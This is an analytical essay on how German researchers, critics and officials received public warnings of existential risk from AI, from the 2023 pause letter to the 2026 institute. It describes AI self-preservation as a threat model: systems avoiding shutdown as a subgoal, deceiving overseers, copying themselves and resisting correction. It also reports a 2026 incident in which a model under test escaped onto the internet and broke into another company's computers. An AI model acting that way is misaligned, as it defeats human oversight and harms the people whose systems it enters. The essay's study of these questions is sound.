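# How German AI researchers and policymakers received warnings of existential risk from AI

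## The warnings and the Germans they were addressed to

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or permanently and drastically reduces humanity's future prospects. Philosophers and some computer scientists had discussed it for years before 2023, when prominent AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies began to sign public warnings. In Germany, most researchers and officials at first set these warnings aside. On 30 March 2023, Rehm, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Berlin, told a mailing list that the first open letter was "nothing but hype" (Rehm, 2023). Three years later, the federal government founded an institute to assess the most capable AI models. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) dates the decision to 8 June 2026 and the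 formal announcement to 31 August.

Those dates are only weak evidence that anyone changed their mind about existential risk. Rehm gave only his own view, in a message of a few lines. The 2026 decision, as Pralle and colleagues read it, seems to concern mainly cybersecurity, which a government can worry about without believing that AI could end humanity. People who reject the argument behind the warnings reject different parts of it, so we have to examine each part separately to tell who changed their mind, and about what.

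### The argument, step by step

In its most common form the argument has four steps.

1. Capability: developers build AI systems that outperform humans in practically every intellectual task (superintelligence) and that can act in the world.
2. Goals: at least one such system pursues goals that conflict with what people want.
3. Control: people can no longer correct, stop or contain that system (loss of control).
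4. Catastrophe: the system's actions kill all or most of humanity, or permanently take its future out of its hands.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the Université de Montréal, has given one of the fuller accounts of how the first two steps could happen. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) summarises his view that AI systems had so far pursued goals mainly in closed settings such as chess and Go, but would soon pursue them by acting in the real world. Bengio saw four ways the goals could go wrong. A malicious person could give the system a harmful instruction. A well-meaning person could specify the goal badly. The system could adopt a subgoal that serves its task but does too much harm to people. In the longer term, something like evolutionary pressure could favour systems that look after their own survival.

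The argument depends heavily on the subgoal case, because that case leads from the goals step to the control step. If an operator gives a system a task that takes a month, the system will finish only if nobody switches it off in the meantime. Avoiding shutdown therefore helps with the task, whatever the task is, even if nobody programmed the system to want to survive. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* listed, among other fears, systems that deceive their overseers, copy themselves and resist attempts to shut them down.

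The last step does not follow automatically, because people could lose control of a system that then did little damage. Those who expect the worst think the damage would be far greater if the system were superintelligent. Paul Christiano, OpenAI's former head of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), wrote that without better alignment he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently, and that then "most people could die".

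Because each step presupposes the ones before it, the probabilities multiply:

P(catastrophe) = P(capability) × P(goals, given capability) × P(control lost, given both) × P(catastrophe, given all three)

Putting each factor at 80 per cent gives 41 per cent, and putting each at 50 per cent gives about 6. Someone who thinks superintelligence impossible gets zero, whatever the other factors are. These inputs are illustrative, but they show how people who differ moderately on each step can end up with very different estimates. The published estimates are also judgements, since there is no past record to count from. Axios reports 10 to 20 per cent from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, and more than 10 per cent within a decade from Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic. It adds that inside an AI laboratory such a figure can be shorthand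 for enormous uncertainty.

The formula leaves out deliberate misuse. If a person uses AI to design a pathogen, the system is following instructions, so disaster requires no loss of control. Bengio counted the malicious user among his four cases, even as the main one. The distinction matters a good deal for how Germans received the warnings, since an official can take misuse very seriously and still regard loss of control as fanciful.

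### What the five main texts asked for

Rehm's remark was about the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter dated 22 March 2023. The institute, a think tank with staff in the United States and Europe, works against extreme risks from technology. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The pause was meant to leave time to develop shared, independently audited safety rules. The letter had more than 30,000 signatures after a year, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024).

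The letter's questions range from propaganda and the automation of jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might replace people and the "loss of control of our civilization", but it does not use the word "extinction". Its first footnote lists both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding book of the field, and the "stochastic parrots" paper co-written by Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. Bender then attacked the letter, and Rehm referred his readers to her critique.

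The *Statement on AI Risk*, which the American non-profit Center for AI Safety published on 30 May 2023, brought extinction into the warnings. In a single sentence, its signatories called for the "risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. DW remarked at the time that the sentence left out what the danger was, how to reduce it and who should do so.

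The Global Call for AI Red Lines (in French, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*) appeared in September 2025, during the session of the United Nations General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable international limits for AI. The organisers, led by Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, endorse no particular limit. Their examples of uses to prohibit include mass surveillance and giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons, so a person can sign the call without holding any view on superintelligence.

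A month later, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence, which by its own count drew almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably", and strong public support. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks "ban" is the wrong word and sees the statement as a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice, that demand may amount to a ban for as long as nobody can meet the conditions.

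In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They argued that once AI does the research on AI, progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the results, which bears on the capability step. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a request for the means to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. The employees did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *Angst vor dem eigenen Wettlauf*, a report in the Austrian newspaper Kurier, connects the appeal with an incident shortly before, in which an OpenAI model under test got onto the open internet by itself and broke into another AI company's computers.

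Strictly speaking, only the one-sentence statement of May 2023 is an extinction warning, meaning a public statement that advanced AI could kill all or most of humanity. The other four rely on the capability and control steps and leave the last step to the reader or to the accompanying material. None of the five singled out Germany, so Germans had to decide for themselves whether the warnings concerned them. The signatories of 2023 addressed the laboratories first, and those of July 2026 addressed the US government. Only the red lines call was addressed mainly to governments in general.

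### Who the Germans were

University professors quickly commented on both sides. Holger Hoos, a computer scientist at RWTH Aachen, signed the pause letter. In the Humboldt Foundation's *Europe must invest in AI*, he explained that he wanted the pause in order to understand the weaknesses of current systems and the rules they require. Urs Gasser, who studies the governance of digital technology at the Technical University of Munich, argued in TUM's *A freeze in training artificial intelligence won't help* (2023) that the letter distracted from important questions. Professors of this rank can reach the federal government directly. FAU's *AI recommendations for the German government* reports that the holders of Humboldt professorships in AI, a highly endowed German research award, unanimously agreed on seven recommendations and sent them to the government.

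Germany also has large research institutes outside the universities. DFKI, a non-profit company with sites in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Berlin and elsewhere, works closely with industry. The Fraunhofer institutes do applied research, much of it under contract, and the Max Planck institutes do basic research. Other institutes specialise in technology assessment, which studies the consequences of technologies in order to advise parliaments and the public. A technology assessment office also serves the Bundestag, the federal parliament.

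Digital-rights groups had set their agenda before the warnings arrived. AlgorithmWatch in Berlin investigates how automated decisions affect people. FIfF, an association of computer professionals for peace and social responsibility, belongs to critical informatics, a German tradition of computer scientists and scholars in related fields who study computing as an exercise of power and responsibility. The third 2025 issue of its journal (FIfF, 2025) has articles on biometric face recognition, the interior minister's security legislation and autonomous weapons. All of this work concerns dangers that come from how people and states use machines that work as intended.

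The Federal Ministry for Digital Affairs and State Modernisation (BMDS), under Karsten Wildberger, has been the main actor in the federal government since 2025. Wildberger's starting point is economic. Wildberger (2026), in *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, opened a Bundestag speech on the EU's AI Act with the example of a Munich founder whose first customer was American because the US legal framework was quicker to deal with. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles cybersecurity. The Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) coordinates enforcement of the AI Act and, according to Bundesnetzagentur (2026), supervises products in sectors that previously had no regulator. The European Commission's AI Office, rather than either German agency, has the main responsibility for frontier AI under the Act because it supervises the obligations on general-purpose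 models. German officials therefore had a defensible reason to regard the subject as someone else's responsibility.

The organisations that wanted Germany to take up existential risk from AI were small. KIRA, a centre for AI risks and impacts, is a gUG, the German legal form for a non-profit company with very little capital. In March 2025 it declared in the Lobbyregister (*AI Security Institute*, 2025) that it was lobbying for a scientific institute on AI security, without regulatory powers. Campaigners such as the German supporters of PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, took the warning to the public. By June 2026 a much larger organisation, the digital industry association Bitkom (2026), was using some of the same vocabulary. It listed research to reduce the risks of loss of control among the tasks it wanted a German institute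 to have.

### Four ways of not being persuaded

The early German reaction was quiet. In *Tech Experts Are Calling for an AI Moratorium*, Spies (2023) observed that no German politician had called for a moratorium and that the debate was about matters such as AI in homework and exams. But the lack of calls for a moratorium is rather poor evidence of what people believed about the risk. Spies also cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who thought parts of AI "very dangerous" but did not ask for a moratorium. People who were in fact unpersuaded by the warnings held at least four different attitudes.

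Some think the risk is impossible because they reject one step of the argument outright, usually the one about capability. Goudarzi (2023) gave a familiar reason in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that language models predict text from patterns and understand nothing. This may well be true of the models of 2023, but it counts against the capability step only if later systems have the same limit, and advances in autonomy and cyber capability since then have made that harder to assume.

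Others accept that every step could happen but think the risk is remote, either because they multiply the probabilities and get a tiny number or because they expect superintelligence to be many decades away. New evidence can change this forecast, and it does not settle what to do, because a 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of 80 million. The usual reply is that if the probability is invented, so is the toll. But a risk that is hard to measure is not necessarily small. The Science Media Center Germany, which collects expert comment for journalists, gathered statements from Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues (2026) in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* and summarised the risks as real but difficult to measure.

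A person can also regard the risk as real but a poor priority. This view fits the distraction claim, that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from harms AI already does. Gasser's 2023 objection points in this direction. Spies quotes Christoph Meinel, then head of the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, as wishing that Germans would first put their energy into building AI systems, since it was too early to fix permanent rules for them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* counters the distraction claim by saying that governments and industry must confront immediate and future risks together. Whether they can do both depends on budgets and attention, which the four steps do not address.

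Finally, some critics distrust the people giving the warnings. Goudarzi reports that Bender responded to the extinction statement by saying that "AI bros" were pointing at a monster "to distract everyone from their practices", including data theft and heavy energy use. Such criticism often accompanies the hype claim, that extinction warnings exaggerate what AI can do and so benefit those who sell it. The hype claim came back in September 2026, weeks before Anthropic's planned stock market flotation, when, according to Axios, many saw Hubinger's estimate as either a blunder or fear marketing. Bad motives would not change whether any of the four steps is true. They do affect how far outsiders should trust a company's claims about systems that only the company can examine, and in 2023 hardly anyone in Germany could examine them.

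## The case from critical informatics that extinction warnings are hype and a distraction

Bender's remark about "AI bros" was a jab. Scholars in critical informatics built a full argument out of the same suspicion. It contains five claims, which the people who hold it usually make together:

- Talk of AI "deciding" or "wanting" things credits machines with agency they do not have.
- Such talk shifts responsibility away from the companies and authorities that build and use the machines.
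- People who issue the warnings bring a disputed ethics, longtermism, into policy without declaring it.
- The warnings divert attention from harms that AI already does.
- The companies that sell AI gain from them.

Only the claim about agency bears directly on whether an AI system could escape human control, since someone could accept the other four claims and still expect that to happen.

### Weizenbaum's legacy

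In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a Berlin-born computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a chat program that imitated a psychotherapist. It put a word from the user's message into a ready-made question ("Do you enjoy being X?") or gave a stock reply ("Please go on."). Weizenbaum wanted to show how easy it is to simulate understanding. Rehak (2025) recounts in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that Weizenbaum was astonished to find people, some of them professionals, crediting the program with empathy and a personality. Computer scientists still call this tendency the ELIZA effect.

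The experience made Weizenbaum one of the fiercest critics of his own field. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not hand some tasks over to computers, even if computers can do them. The title of the 1978 German edition translates as "The power of computers and the powerlessness of reason".

Someone who has learned from Weizenbaum asks who ordered a new system and for what purpose, who decided that a machine should do the job at all, and who is liable when it goes wrong. They do not ask what the machine wants, because in their view it wants nothing. FIfF has been asking such questions for decades, and its journal, *FIfF-Kommunikation*, was in its forty-first year in 2024. The December 2024 issue, *Künstliche Intelligenz zwischen euphorischen Erwartungen und dystopischen Szenarien* ("Artificial intelligence between euphoric expectations and dystopian scenarios"),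 includes a section from netzpolitik.org, a German news site for digital rights. Its articles cover the trade in personal data and online shops that make money from sexualised deepfakes, both cases in which a court could identify who was responsible.

The charge of hype is strongest when it covers euphoric promises about AI as well as dystopian warnings. Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski (2024), in *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence*, find a "crude technological determinism" in the expectation that AI will more or less automatically raise prosperity and transform society. Heiland, Schütt and colleagues (2024), in *Mythos der Maschine?*, see the same mythologising in talk of AI as a saviour, and connect it with the concentration of power in large technology companies. For these critics, people who predict catastrophe make the same mistake as people who promote AI, because both treat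 it as something that arrives by itself.

Not everyone in critical informatics dismissed the warnings. In *„Mein Leben wird ganz wunderbar“*, an introduction to AI for the civil-liberties organisation Humanistische Union, Hügel reports the scientists' fear that self-improving AI could displace humans in the long run, and that people might not notice when development passes a tipping point. He then turns to concrete risks and the AI Act.

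### Machines that want nothing

Rainer Rehak of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin has set out the claim about agency in most detail. He first did so in German in December 2023, in *Zwischen Macht und Mythos* (Rehak, 2023), which already contained the core of the argument he took to an international conference in 2025.

Rehak argues that an agent needs its own intention, an inner representation of the situation, the ability to act otherwise, a moment of conscious decision and, ultimately, responsibility. In his view, AI systems have none of these. Their purposes come from outside, and they behave deterministically. ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question because its developers built in random parameters. Even startling behaviour, such as the crashes caused by high-frequency trading software, comes from complexity or error and can be explained without assuming that the software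 intended anything.

The word "autonomous" misleads in the same way. Engineers originally used it for machines with some flexibility in how they reached goals set by people, so Rehak prefers "automated driving" to "autonomous driving". He also denies that AI systems can lie, because a liar has to know the truth and deliberately depart from it, whereas a language model repeatedly works out a likely next word. He coined the term "Zeitgeist AI" for the loosest usage, which covers anything from statistics to robot dogs. He cites a 2022 report on German public administration which found that offices often described conventional software as AI.

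From all this Rehak concludes that we should expect neither salvation by a good AI nor extinction by an uncontrollable one.

The best reply to the sceptics came in March 2024, when Reinhard Heil, who works on technology assessment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), put their objections to Karl von Wendt in the interview *Künstliche Intelligenz außer Kontrolle?* Von Wendt took a doctorate on AI in 1988 and writes novels about its dangers under the name Karl Olsberg. He said that AI does not have to think as we do, just as an aeroplane does not have to flap its wings. A system only has to pursue some goal, and plan with a model of the world that includes itself, for people to lose control of it. Avoiding shutdown then helps the system achieve its goal, as in Bengio's subgoal case, and so does resisting any attempt to change it.

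None of this requires consciousness, or intention in Rehak's demanding sense. Rehak's own account of automation, in which people set the goals and the system then dynamically pursues them, comes close to describing what von Wendt fears. Von Wendt's example is the enchanted broom in Goethe's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". The broom has no ambitions, and whether or not we call it an agent, it floods the house because it carries out its order and the apprentice does not know how to stop it.

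Rehak also argues, more practically, that AI systems are tools because manufacturers and operators modify them when they do not serve their purpose. But whether they will always be able to do so is the point in dispute. Their past success is some evidence that they will, though it comes from systems less capable than the ones the warnings are about. Rehak seems to recognise this, since he limits the argument to the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general cognitive abilities rather than skill in one field. His case therefore depends more on whether AI can reach that level of capability than on how agency is defined. He classes all existing systems, including large language models, as narrow AI and sees no reliable evidence that current computer architectures could produce anything else.

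That judgement now looks dated. The two versions of the argument, published eighteen months apart, give the same examples of language models, including Google's Bard, a name Google had dropped by the time of the second version. One could well describe the OpenAI model that broke into another company's computers in the summer of 2026 as a malfunctioning tool, but the distinction would have mattered little to the people whose computers it entered.

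The ELIZA effect remains a good reason to be cautious about treating a chatbot's statements as evidence. A chatbot that writes about its longing for freedom shows only that it can write such sentences, which we would expect from its training texts. Rehak does not dismiss the problem of control altogether. He writes that the complexity and controllability of these systems "must be kept in view", and adds that suitable methods and regulations have long existed but politicians have not wanted to use them. He thinks AI raises the same kind of questions that arose when organisations began to use cement, differential equations or sniffer dogs.

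### Who answers for the machine

Rehak worries about the same vocabulary for a legal and political reason. Calling AI an independent agent draws attention away from the firms and authorities that program or buy it for their own ends. A newspaper that reports that "AI takes jobs away" leaves out the managers who decided to cut them, and a citizen who hears that "the system" refused a loan may not think of complaining to the bank. If a chatbot spreads falsehoods, any legal claim has to be made against the company behind it.

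This is the most useful part of the critique, and it holds whatever one thinks about extinction. But it does not clearly count against the warnings, which need not excuse anybody. Saying that a company may lose control of its product is an accusation against the company, and the pause letter was addressed to the laboratories and asked them to stop.

Von Wendt compared AI to a building contractor, who may misunderstand the order, cut corners or leave defects that show up only years later. He told Heil that AI is worse because nobody can claim damages from it or take it to court. A critic in Weizenbaum's tradition would answer that one can sue the company that built it. That is right for most harms but not for the largest, because liability deters a firm only up to the value of what the firm owns. A company worth 500 billion euros can lose no more than that, whether its product ruins one country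 or all of them, and after an extinction there would be nobody to bring the case. So a person who cares about responsibility has a reason to want strict rules before the harm occurs. Rehak himself has called large AI systems the nuclear power of the digital world. He means that only powerful organisations can run them, but the comparison also supports strict rules, since no state relies on lawsuits alone to keep reactors safe.

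The two sides disagree less about who is to blame than their vocabulary suggests. Heil agreed "one hundred per cent" with von Wendt that safety is easily neglected in a global race for market leadership, and that blind greed has often beaten reason.

### AlgorithmWatch on longtermism

The critique of longtermism comes mainly from AlgorithmWatch. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from late August 2025 or later, Müller and Spielkamp begin by saying that AlgorithmWatch takes current, short-term, mid-term and long-term risks from highly powerful AI systems seriously, a point their opponents often overlook. They object to the outsized attention that AGI receives, and to effective altruism and longtermism, which they hold responsible for it. They define effective altruism as seeking evidence for how to do the most good and relying on impartial calculation. Longtermism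 is the idea that the far-future effects of our actions, such as a change in the probability of extinction, should dominate our decisions.

Müller and Spielkamp first criticise technological determinism. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman has said that his company knows how to build AGI, and the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have written that current trends would have to "grind to a halt" for business to go on as usual. Müller and Spielkamp think that such statements present a speculative assumption as a certainty to which all other policy must adapt. In their view, citizens then ask how to align a superintelligence that is coming in any case, instead of which AI systems they want, who should develop them and within what limits. Environmental damage is also overlooked because people expect AI to deliver fusion power, which might come too late or do nothing about the water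 that data centres use.

This is a fair complaint against Altman, but MacAskill and Moorhouse make a conditional forecast, which is not quite the same as fatalism. It also doesn't apply to people who want to stop the development of superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 demands a prohibition, which would make little sense if its signatories thought superintelligence was inevitable. Von Wendt answered the question AlgorithmWatch wants people to ask when he told Heil that humanity does not really need all-purpose "universal geniuses", and that the money would do more good in specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

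Müller and Spielkamp then criticise longtermists for false precision. Longtermists multiply the probability of an outcome by its value, and if the value includes every generation that might ever live, even a tiny probability outweighs everything else. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a research programme lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million, and a hospital for the same money saves 10,000 lives. The programme comes out ahead if the calculation counts more than 10 billion future lives.

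- Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the programme saves 8,000 lives in expectation, and the hospital wins.
- Counting 100 trillion future people as well, it saves about 100 million, and no hospital could compete.

The result depends entirely on whom we count, and critics can fairly demand that anyone who relies on the larger number say so.

They also distrust the probabilities. We can observe how often a coin lands heads, but the probability of AGI by 2030 is the average of some researchers' survey answers. Müller and Spielkamp write that expected utility theory ideally works with observed frequencies. This claim is too strong, because the statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to build the theory on personal degrees of belief, and governments make decisions about nuclear war and new pandemics without past frequencies to rely on. Their practical worry is still valid, since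 a figure that its own author calls unstable can end up in a briefing paper without the caveat.

Their own alternative has the same weakness. They suggest that human rights violations could erode democracy, which could cause coordination to fail and make existential threats impossible to deal with. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as misaligned AI. They may be right, but they admit that the supposed bias against such complicated paths would need empirical research. The last step of their argument also assumes that there are existential threats to deal with.

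The deepest criticism is that the approach only looks neutral. Everyone agrees that extinction is bad, so a policy against it seems to stand above politics, and the arguments about who holds power and who bears the burdens never take place. The calculation gives more weight to whatever can be counted, and it leaves out basic rights understood as limits that no benefit elsewhere can outweigh. Müller and Spielkamp accept that future people matter, and they say that work on present accountability and research on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. In practice, they argue, a method that always ranks extinction first cannot treat a present injustice as comparably important. Their distraction claim would therefore apply even if money were unlimited, because one framework would still override the other.

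The one-sentence statement on extinction risk of May 2023 does not mention future generations, and its case need not rest on them. If the risk is 1 per cent, the expected deaths among people now alive are enough to make it a global priority on almost any view of ethics, though if it is one in a million, the case probably does depend on people who do not exist yet. The dispute about longtermism therefore matters most to those who think the risk very small. Hinton, who puts it at 10 to 20 per cent, could reject longtermism and keep his conclusion. Warnings can also be based on rights. A paper by Bajgar and Horenovsky, which Heil and his Karlsruhe colleagues later included in their literature review, derives long-term AI safety from the right to life and the security of the person.

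Longtermists did develop much of the argument and funded its spread. This explains why so many people have heard it, but an idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Von Wendt made the same point about motives to Heil, saying he understood why people mistrust Elon Musk or Altman but thought it arrogant of the columnist Sascha Lobo to call scientists such as Hinton and Bengio useful idiots. He wanted the public to discuss the scientists' arguments.

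Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch instead want methods for assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights, with affected people taking part. They also want research on language models in particular places, such as AlgorithmWatch's tests before German state elections, in which safeguards against misinformation failed to recognise regional candidates properly. They call for journalism about data centres, discrimination and the workers who train AI. They are open to forecasting, provided that a focus on numbers does not lead people to neglect justice and autonomy, and they hope to leave behind institutions that can face "whatever future arrives".

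The list is incomplete and describes one small organisation's work, but nothing on it would help anyone find out whether a powerful model resists correction. An organisation that takes long-term risks seriously will eventually have to say who should do that work.

### What the Karlsruhe team found in 81 papers

KIT's Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) ran a project on existential risk from AI, funded by the federal research ministry, which also funded Rehak's work. According to ITAS's *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence*, the project ran from 2024 to 2025 and examined whether AI could escape control and so become an existential risk to humanity. Heil's team planned to review the literature, put the results to experts in a Delphi survey (several rounds, in which participants can revise their answers after seeing the group's), and then interview experts about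 the situation in Germany. ITAS's list of publications includes the review but no survey results.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil published that review, *AI going rogue?* (2026), in the journal *AI and Ethics*. They examined which concepts, probabilities and unspoken assumptions make it seem plausible that AI will escape control. They did not try to determine whether it will, because they hold that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged more or less plausible. On 27 September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic literature, Scopus and Web of Science, for texts that combine AI with terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" or "rogue AI". They found 233 entries, or 188 without duplicates. They narrowed these to 110 by reading the abstracts and to 81 by reading the full texts. At least two of the three researchers read each paper. They chose peer-reviewed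 work because they assumed it would contain the better arguments.

The papers that Bareis and colleagues in Karlsruhe reviewed disappointed them. Many measure AI against humans in contests, from the Turing test to chess and Go, and then infer general ability from success at one task. The team sees this drama even in the name of a well-known benchmark, "Humanity's Last Exam". A considerable number of papers also bring in consciousness or sentience. One defines intelligent machines as sentient, and another predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. These papers tend to switch from AI to AGI, usually without defining it, and present machine consciousness as a matter of time. The team asks how adding more computing power is supposed to produce something of a different kind.

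Bareis and colleagues then look at the numbers. One paper argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another suggests that language agents could lower the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AGI to about 0.05 per cent. The team thinks such figures sway readers in a way that careful description does not, because they make a claim seem objective and its author seem an expert. If a measure is said to reduce the risk of catastrophe by a given percentage, it seems irresponsible not to take it. The image of AGI as a sudden flash, after which it is too late, adds urgency, as do phrases such as "going rogue" and "gaining the upper hand". The team describes the underlying move with a phrase from the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, "radical foreshortening of the conditional". A writer starts with "if AI could do this" and a page later has dropped the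 "if" and is discussing what we must do now.

The largest gap they find is that hardly any of the papers mention chips, energy, investment, ownership or geopolitics, although AI cannot develop without these. One exception is David Thorstad, who argues that runaway growth in machine intelligence would run into resource limits and the laws of physics. Another is Leggett, who suggests that we already have an uncontrollable superintelligence, the corporate market machine, whose single goal is a return on capital.

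Bareis and colleagues conclude that the futures in this literature are "wishful worries" (the historian David Brock's term for problems it would be nice to have) rather than plausible developments that policymakers should prioritize. They propose testing such a text by asking whether it slips from AI to AGI, whether it treats growth in ability as a given, whether it mentions who owns the infrastructure, and whether its authors have an interest in attracting attention to AI.

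These are good questions, and papers on existential risk that fail to answer them deserve the criticism. But the conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a claim can be true even if 81 papers argue for it badly. The selection of papers weakens the conclusion further. The team observes that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate, but it searched only two databases and so missed much of what the people who worry most read, including a good deal of the technical work on AI safety. The reviewed papers also contain better versions of the argument than the summary suggests. The philosopher Leonard Dung, whom Bareis and colleagues quote, writes that a dangerous system would presumably have to outperform humans in strategically important areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking. Researchers can test for those abilities without settling any question about consciousness.

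The complaint that the warnings ignore material conditions is harder to answer. Von Wendt explicitly told Heil that the reasons for taking uncontrollable AI seriously were theoretical and did not come from the technology, and he conceded that the models of early 2024 did not yet make and follow long-term plans. Critics could reasonably say that this reasoning stays within a closed, formal world. The remedy is to study actual systems and the companies that run them, which both sides should want.

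The Karlsruhe team and AlgorithmWatch make similar arguments about attention and profit. Bareis and colleagues argue that politicians and the public have limited attention, so effort spent on one future is missing elsewhere, and that companies use AGI to raise their own value. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because its profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. This argument leaves out the demand for a pause, which would cost the companies a great deal. The Karlsruhe review also fails to distinguish people who promote AI from people who warn about it. It credits the investor Marc Andreessen with helping to bring the existential-risk agenda into the centre of US policy, while Rehak cites Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World" as an example of the utopian camp.

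Papers taking this position were still appearing at the start of 2026. *AI and Ethics* published the Karlsruhe review on 28 January, and Rehak's conference paper went online as a preprint the same month. But both date from 2025, since the journal had accepted the review in November and Rehak had presented his paper in June. Both rely on a view of AI from before that summer's break-in, when it was easier to say that a language model only produces text.

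## Why the large research institutes did not take up the warnings

Most of the researchers who build AI in Germany also set the warnings aside, but for largely different reasons than critical informatics. They like the technology and want German industry and science to use more of it. They tend to think that superintelligence is far off or that the idea is confused, so they see little point in planning for a loss of control. Most of them said so in passing, on a mailing list, in a panel discussion or at a press briefing. The main exception is the philosopher Vincent C. Müller, now in Erlangen, who criticized the logic of the warnings in a full paper with Michael Cannon nearly two years before the pause letter.

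### The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence

Rehm called the pause letter "nothing but hype" in reply to Milton Ponson, who had forwarded a news report about it to the list. Ponson thought it was time to reflect when hundreds of experts were sounding the alarm. Rehm did not discuss the experts or any step of the argument, and relied on Bender for the reasons. Less than two hours later, Young (2023) replied that when he finds an unexploded mine, he doesn't wait for "peer-reviewed" confirmation before telling his family not to step on it. That precaution makes sense if someone has found a mine, but Rehm evidently thought nobody had, and neither he nor Young gave the other a reason to change his mind.

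Antonio Krüger, the head of DFKI, was just as brief in the spring of 2025. According to Saarland University (2025), when the broadcaster BR24 asked him whether AI was killing our future, he said no and pointed to its great potential for creating value, "also for us here in Europe". A technology can be both valuable and dangerous, so his answer leaves unclear which step of the argument he rejects. He must have known the arguments well, because the federal government had appointed him as Germany's representative among the 96 experts who worked on the international report on the safety of advanced AI, according to DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The British government had initiated that report in 2023, and the final version came out in January 2025.

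Daniel Sonntag, a scientific director at DFKI, sounded more worried at the IJCAI conference in Bremen in 2026. He told Elena Müller, in *We're Deploying Systems Faster Than We Can Build Safeguards*, that highly capable systems were coming into use faster than society was establishing safeguards and meaningful oversight. In the same interview he described "weak AI", the older term for systems that do particular tasks without general intelligence, as something positive. His worry does not imply that he expects extinction, and it is not evidence of whether Rehm or Krüger has changed his mind. Still, his view is very different from "nothing but hype", and DFKI also wants the new German AI Safety and Security Institute to have a broad remit.

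### Robots, pizza and asteroids

At a discussion held by AIhub, a website about AI research, in July 2023, the moderator asked six researchers from five countries whether any of them was really worried about an existential threat (AIhub, 2023). Oskar von Stryk, a roboticist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, answered that "the existential threat to humans is the human". He argued that technology does nothing by itself, so everything depends on how people use it and the remedy is to educate them, though he added that this was perhaps too naive. He preferred to work on problems that are certain to come, such as care in an ageing society, and regarded the existential risks as merely potential.

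Von Stryk rejects the control step more or less by definition, since nobody can lose control of technology if it never does anything by itself. But people can lose control of a thing that has no intentions, as the apprentice does of the broom in Goethe's poem. He also prefers to address problems that are certain over those that are only potential. That is reasonable when the potential problem is small, but people also prepare for serious problems that are unlikely, as when they insure their houses against fire. His technical objection, which concerns the capability step, was that systems such as ChatGPT have learned without understanding and give a stupid answer as soon as one asks a deeper question. This objection has held up less well, since later models can handle far deeper questions, whether or not we call that understanding.

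Kristian Kersting, who works on machine learning at the same university, rejects the capability step. At a press briefing on 1 December 2023, shortly after OpenAI had dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, he said that he would not see AGI in his lifetime. According to the transcript, Science Media Center's *Ist KI auf dem Weg zur Superintelligenz?* (2023), he remarked that ChatGPT had turned one the day before and still could not blow out a birthday candle. He added that no existing system could do everything that people manage with a little practice, such as baking a pizza and playing the cello.

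All this was true, but a system could be dangerous without most of these abilities. Someone in the audience asked Kersting about such an AI, one that had no sense of touch but surpassed humans in many intellectual fields. He replied that if AGI means a system that solves every task one can think of, it cannot exist, because some statements may be true although we will never find the proof. But that limit applies to people too, and a system could break into a computer network without being able to prove every true statement.

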